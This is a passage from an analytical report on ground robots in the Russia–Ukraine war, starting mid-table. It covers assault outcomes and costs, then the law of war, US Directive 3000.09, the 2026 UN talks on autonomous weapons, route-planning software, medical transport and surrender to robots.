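| Decision | Attacks with remotely controlled robots | "Gryphon" landings |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Commanders | Commanders |
| The route | Crews, as far as is known | Drone crew to the landing place, then unclear |
| The next few metres | Operator | "Autonomous" in some accounts; no technical evidence |
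| Response to an enemy | Operator and drone pilots | Unclear |
| Use of force | Operator | Unclear; stated policy requires a person |
| Turning back | Operator, but explosive robots seldom return | Probably nobody, since the robots are expendable |

### Reaching, destroying, clearing and holding

| Case | Reached | Destroyed | Cleared | Held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uran-9, Syria, reported 2018 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
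| Lyptsi, December 2024 | Not clear | Yes, says the brigade | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kharkiv region, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, a dugout | Yes, by surrender | By the brigade's soldiers |
| Novoselivka, November 2025 | Yes, soldiers in undergrowth | One killed, one wounded | With an FPV drone | Not reported |
| 100th Brigade, May 2026 | Yes | Probably, a shelter | Not reported | Not reported |
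| Vivaldi, autumn 2026 | Yes, says the corps | Yes, says the corps | Robots ahead, infantry behind | By Ukrainian forces, with infantry |
| 28 robots, reported November 2026 | Not clear | Not reported | No | No |

There is good evidence that robots can reach a position and destroy something there without infantry. Several units report such attacks, there is footage of some of them, and the task is simple enough for a cheap vehicle with an operator and a drone overhead. Losing the robot also matters least in this task, because an explosive robot is lost whether or not the attack succeeds.

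Clearing a position is much harder. A trench system has bends and side rooms, and its dugouts may have more than one exit. A robot at the entrance can see only as far as its light reaches, and not past the first corner. Going down steps may cut its radio link, and a drone overhead can't see underground. Infantry have to go in and look, at great risk. Machines seem to have cleared a position alone only in the July 2025 case, and that position was emptied because the defenders walked out.

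Robots can help hold ground. The Third Army Corps has said that one of its machine-gun robots held a front-line position for 45 days, with breaks for maintenance and ammunition. Such a robot is useful for covering a road or a gap between trees because it doesn't need sleep and can't be wounded. But the corps was describing the defence of a position that Ukraine already controlled and could resupply. A robot that has just reached a captured trench has a partly drained battery and only its remaining ammunition, and it can't dig, repair a radio mast or search a prisoner.

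### Are failed attacks acceptable?

Matusiak argues that the main achievement of the 28-robot attack was to set a precedent, because it put no Ukrainian infantryman at risk. Axe thinks the defeat "won't matter much", because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack of the same size could succeed.

This view is strong if the alternative is to send people. A failed infantry assault across the same ground might have killed or wounded most of a platoon, and trained soldiers take far longer to replace than robots. A failed robot attack also makes the defenders use up drones and reveal where they launch them from. Khartiia's commanders treated their attack partly as a test, and an army can more readily accept failure as a way to learn when it loses only machines.

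Numbers help too. Suppose each robot has a 10% chance of reaching the trench, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

where n is the number of robots. With three robots it is 27%, and with 28 it is 95%. A large group can also overwhelm the defenders if they have fewer pilots than there are robots. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because one jammer, or one team of drone pilots with a clear view of the only track, can stop the whole group. That may be what happened near Lyman.

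Losing robots in a failed assault is better than losing soldiers, but the losses still matter. At the 3rd Assault Brigade's base price of about $22,000, 28 robots would cost $616,000 without weapons. If the defenders used five $500 drones to stop each robot, they would have spent $70,000. The robots could instead have made four supply trips each, carrying 200 kilograms a trip, and delivered about 22 tons. That is more than two weeks of what the brigade's robots take to forward positions. If soldiers have to deliver those supplies instead, the assault has still put people at risk.

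Critics can also reply that aerial drones decide the outcome of these assaults. An FPV drone killed the last man at Novoselivka, drones led the prisoners back in July 2025, and Russian drones apparently defeated the 28 robots. Vivaldi fits the same pattern, if ISW is right about why it succeeded. Ground robots are still useful because they can carry a 300-kilogram charge, far more than an FPV drone can lift, and can drive up to an entrance under a roof. But whether they arrive seems to depend on which side controls the air just above the battlefield.

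Treating a position as "cleared" after a robot attack could endanger the infantry who enter next. At Novoselivka, two of the three Russians survived the robot's explosion. In a dugout, survivors like these might be out of sight, armed and expecting soldiers to enter.

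## Law and policy on human judgement over force

Under international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, soldiers may attack a survivor in such a dugout who reaches for a rifle, but not one who is unconscious, too badly wounded to fight or clearly trying to surrender. The law places duties on states and people, not on machines, so the commander who sends a robot is answerable for the attack.

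### One mission under three rules

Suppose enemy soldiers fired from a farmhouse yesterday, and a commander wants to destroy it with an explosive charge carried by a remotely steered robot. Software has picked a route through a half-empty village, and the drive will take 40 minutes.

The rule of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives, but not on civilians or civilian objects. A farmhouse is normally civilian. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that it is a military objective only while it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If the soldiers left overnight and the owners came back to feed their animals, the farmhouse is civilian again, even if the planner's map still marks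 it as an enemy position. The robot's thermal camera might show three warm shapes at a window without showing who they are. If doubt remains, attackers must presume that such a building is civilian under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. In an attack on a farmhouse, for example, the harm depends partly on whether a family is sheltering in the cellar next door, which a camera in the lane can't see. The advantage depends on the rest of the battle. Destroying the farmhouse achieves much less if the platoon it threatened has moved away, and the planner may not know about the move. Software could compare the harm with the advantage only if someone had already decided how much weight to give a civilian death.

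The law requires an attacker to take precautions to spare civilians, as far as circumstances allow. The commander has to check the target, choose a method and time that reduce the harm, warn civilians if possible, and cancel the attack if the facts change. A remotely steered robot can help because its operator can keep watching the target and stop the attack at the last moment. That advantage is lost if the link fails and the robot continues without the operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that instructions given beforehand are not enough, and that the law may require the attacker to use a different weapon if that weapon would let a person intervene.

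If the robot selected its own targets, the commander would have to make all these judgements before releasing it. In the ICRC's view, those judgements would have to cover every strike the robot might make, anywhere in its area of operation, for as long as it was active.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American text is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed vehicles that people operate remotely. Its central requirement is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

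The directive's wording doesn't require a person to approve each shot. An officer who studied an area for hours and then released a weapon that picked its own targets might satisfy it. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but most of them need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or mines, among other things. It therefore does not cover a cargo robot that chooses its own way through a village. It might also not cover an explosive robot that a soldier steers into a dugout, if the Pentagon counts the robot as a hand-guided munition. Separately, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by attacking objects, such as incoming drones, do not need the senior approval.

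The directive's future is uncertain. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes a sweeping revision of the previous administration's limits on military AI. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. His concern about testing is reasonable, given Chaney's finding that autonomy often performs worse outside demonstrations.

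The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* suggested tightening the definitions. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check whether a new version has replaced it.

Just Security also points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are "semi-autonomous" only because of doctrine and policy. A new order could therefore change how such a weapon behaves in battle without any change to the machine.

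Congress may define the central phrase itself. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on a proposal that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the weapon selected targets. The monitoring requirement is the most useful addition, because the authority to intervene is of little use when the data arrives late, as it did for the OFFSET commanders.

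### British, Russian, Chinese and Ukrainian positions

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, a 2024 British publication on military AI calls for "appropriate human oversight", while wider British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. Oversight by itself is a weaker requirement than control, because someone can oversee a robot without making any of its decisions.

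Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but that each state should decide what form the control takes. Russia also saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

China made a short statement at the same meeting, welcoming the latest experts' report and supporting further rules within the existing convention. In a 2022 working paper, it had described unacceptable weapons as ones that are lethal, work without human control throughout the task, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and keep learning in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five traits. Norinco's robotic wolves, which wait for permission to fire, would be well outside the definition.

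Ukraine's stated aim of leaving the final decision to a person is stricter on paper because it covers movement as well as force, but it is only an aim for Ukraine's own forces.

### The limits the Red Cross wants

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and autonomous weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the targets, area, duration and number of strikes. It would also prohibit their use where civilians are present and require that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off.

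In August 2026, the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* proposed treaty wording that would ban weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". A second clause would restrict the remaining weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. The reasoning is that a tank remains a military objective when the weapon finds it, but a soldier may be wounded by then, and a bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians.

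These rules would allow a robot to fire by itself at tanks in an empty field, but not to select soldiers in a trench as targets. A robot whose operator chooses each target would not count as an autonomous weapon. If the "Gryphon" robots near Lyman really searched for Russian soldiers without an operator, the ban would apply to them.

The target restriction would heavily constrain armies in Ukraine, where both sides use motorcycles and other light vehicles to reach the front. Such vehicles are usually military objectives only because of how soldiers are using them. The ICRC's example of a risky target is a repurposed utility truck, a type of vehicle that fleeing civilians may also drive. The proposal therefore gives civilians strong protection where they need it most, and armies are likely to resist it for the same reason.

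### The UN talks in 2026

States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to try to agree on the elements of a new instrument.

The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon would still meet the definition if someone had set the type of target beforehand. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on targets, duration, area and the number of attacks. It would also have required that weapons be unable to change their own missions significantly without human involvement.

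The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the report kept a definition and the need for human control and judgement, but that Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The final version dropped ethical considerations, references to design and development, and the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". The group's chair said the measures still rest on people being able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, so the loss is only partial. According to a UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the references to human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

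The next step was the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold supports a treaty, but the formal outcome reported in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) matches his account. The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide whether it should be binding only after that.

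The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The result is a step forward in that the experts now have to produce an instrument, but the states that blocked a treaty in November can block one again in 2028.

Support for binding rules is broad. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, and JURIST cites a campaign group's count of 98 in November. The second count includes states that were "open to" negotiating, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

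There is a similar majority in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. ICRC (2024) reports that 164 states supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. In 2024, 166 states voted for a second resolution and three voted against. In November 2025, 156 supported another resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, where the United States joined Russia in voting against it. These resolutions are not binding, but a majority could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997.

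### Would a treaty help?

Supporters of new law argue that existing law leaves too much open to interpretation. Austria warned in September of many different national approaches. Supporters also want to act before the weapons become common. The ICRC points to blinding laser weapons, which states banned in 1995 before anyone had fielded them. States first tried to regulate landmines with rules on fencing and monitoring, but most later decided that only a ban on anti-personnel mines would be enough.

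Opponents reply that the law of war already applies to every weapon. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. This argument has some merit, because a robot can wait for a clearer view before firing without risking its own life. But a remotely steered robot can do the same, so the argument supports taking soldiers out of danger more than letting software choose targets. Autonomy helps mainly when jamming cuts the link to the operator, and no one can correct the robot's mistakes then.

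The harder objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons is that inspectors would struggle to prove a violation. A robot with an operator may look identical to one without, and switching between the two may take only a software setting. The states most likely to use these weapons might also refuse to join. The ICRC admits that reluctant military powers have kept anti-personnel mines from being completely eliminated, but it also reports a vast decrease in mine victims since the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly do some good without universal membership, by changing what its members buy and how they train their soldiers. It would probably do least in a war between states that had refused to join.

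### Software that chooses the route or the plan

Nearly all these texts concern the moment when a weapon selects and attacks a target. The ICRC's legal paper says that autonomous navigation does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, and it leaves out software that helps people make decisions. The American definitions, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, also focus on selecting and attacking targets. A program that decides which street an armed robot takes, and when, could therefore fall outside the special rules even though it largely determines whom the robot meets.

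The general law of war still applies. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* says that it covers all means and methods of warfare, and counts decision-support software and logistics as military uses of AI. Armies must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including unarmed supply runs. The rules on precautions also apply to "those who plan" an attack. But these duties don't specify what a person must check before accepting a computer-generated route.

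Planning a robot's route through a village illustrates the case for requiring human judgement. ARGUS weighs travel time against the risk from enemy observers, and neither measure includes civilians. EnCoMP's robot earned points for using large, dense objects as cover, and in a village those would often be houses. A planner built on such scores might send a robot past occupied homes because they provide good cover. An enemy drone attacking the robot would then endanger the people inside, even if the robot was carrying only water. If the robot was armed, a gunner who suddenly saw figures in a doorway would have seconds to judge a situation that the planner had created an hour earlier. Automation bias makes a busy officer less likely to have questioned the route.

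The opposite view is that this software is an ordinary planning aid, like a map or a staff officer's recommendation. The commander can reject its route, and a person still has to judge any attack separately. Requiring a legal judgement for every change of direction would make self-driving useless, since the robot could not steer round a crater by itself. Planning software might protect civilians better than a tired officer would, if it had current information about where the civilians were.

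The planning-aid argument is convincing for steering round craters and for an unarmed robot crossing empty fields. It is much weaker for an armed robot on a village street, where a person ought to approve the route and time after seeing who is likely to be there. If the robot also selects its own targets, the route is already part of the legal assessment the ICRC describes, because the commander has to consider every possible strike in the area. Making the planner penalise routes near civilians would help, but only if someone kept the map of civilians' locations up to date.

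### Robots that carry ammunition out and casualties back

Additional Protocol I, to which both Russia and Ukraine are parties, protects medical transports from attack. It defines a medical transport as one assigned exclusively to medical transportation under the control of a competent authority. The definition doesn't require a driver aboard, so a robot that permanently carries only casualties and medical supplies could qualify.

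Many robots in Ukraine do several jobs. One that carries ammunition to the front is a lawful target on the way out. The Protocol allows temporary medical transports, as long as their use is exclusively medical throughout the period. A unit could argue that the return journey with a casualty qualifies, provided the robot carries no weapon or other military cargo. An enemy drone pilot, however, would see the same vehicle that delivered ammunition an hour earlier. The unit could mark it with a red cross for the return journey, but would have to remove the emblem before the next load of ammunition.

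A wounded soldier is protected whatever he is riding on, so a pilot who knows he is aboard a robot may not target him. Opinions differ on whether the pilot may attack the robot itself if it is not a medical transport. The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention says that attackers must count expected harm to the wounded when they assess proportionality. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that a military objective may be attacked even if wounded soldiers are present, though attackers must take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to them.

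An army could avoid most of this uncertainty by reserving some robots for casualties. They could then carry only medical supplies on the way out, leaving less capacity for other cargo when robots are scarce. The legal protection might also do little in practice. Drones have already hit robots carrying wounded soldiers in this war, and nobody has established whether the pilots knew who was aboard.

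### Surrendering to a robot

Additional Protocol I also forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. That includes a soldier who clearly signals an intention to surrender and does not then fight or try to escape. The operator in the July 2025 surrender could see the signal, so the legal duty not to attack was clear.

The answer is less clear if the picture has frozen. Suppose a soldier comes out of a dugout with his hands up, and the operator, whose last clear image is 30 seconds old, detonates the robot. The operator could argue that the law does not demand the impossible. Artillery crews often can't see a surrender either, and nobody expects them to stop firing when they can't. But the operator knows that the picture is old, and because the robot has driven right up to the soldier, he has good reason to think that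 someone is watching through its camera. The words "should recognise" give some support to the case against the operator, especially since waiting for the picture to return would usually risk only the vehicle.

Software that selects its own targets makes the problem worse, because surrender has no single agreed signal. The ICRC notes that some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. It adds that a soldier putting down a rifle might look to a sensor like one preparing to shoot. An agreed signal that machines could recognise would help, but some soldiers might not know it, and others might fake it to get close, even though feigning surrender in order to kill is illegal.

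Using such weapons in large numbers could break another rule, the ban on fighting so that there will be no survivors. Hitoshi Nasu, a legal scholar quoted by the ICRC, argues that deploying autonomous weapons that cannot identify and spare the victims of war would violate that ban. The ICRC is more cautious, saying that such use may violate the ban, depending on the circumstances. It says the danger is greatest with swarms, because several machines may strike people who are already wounded or have given up.
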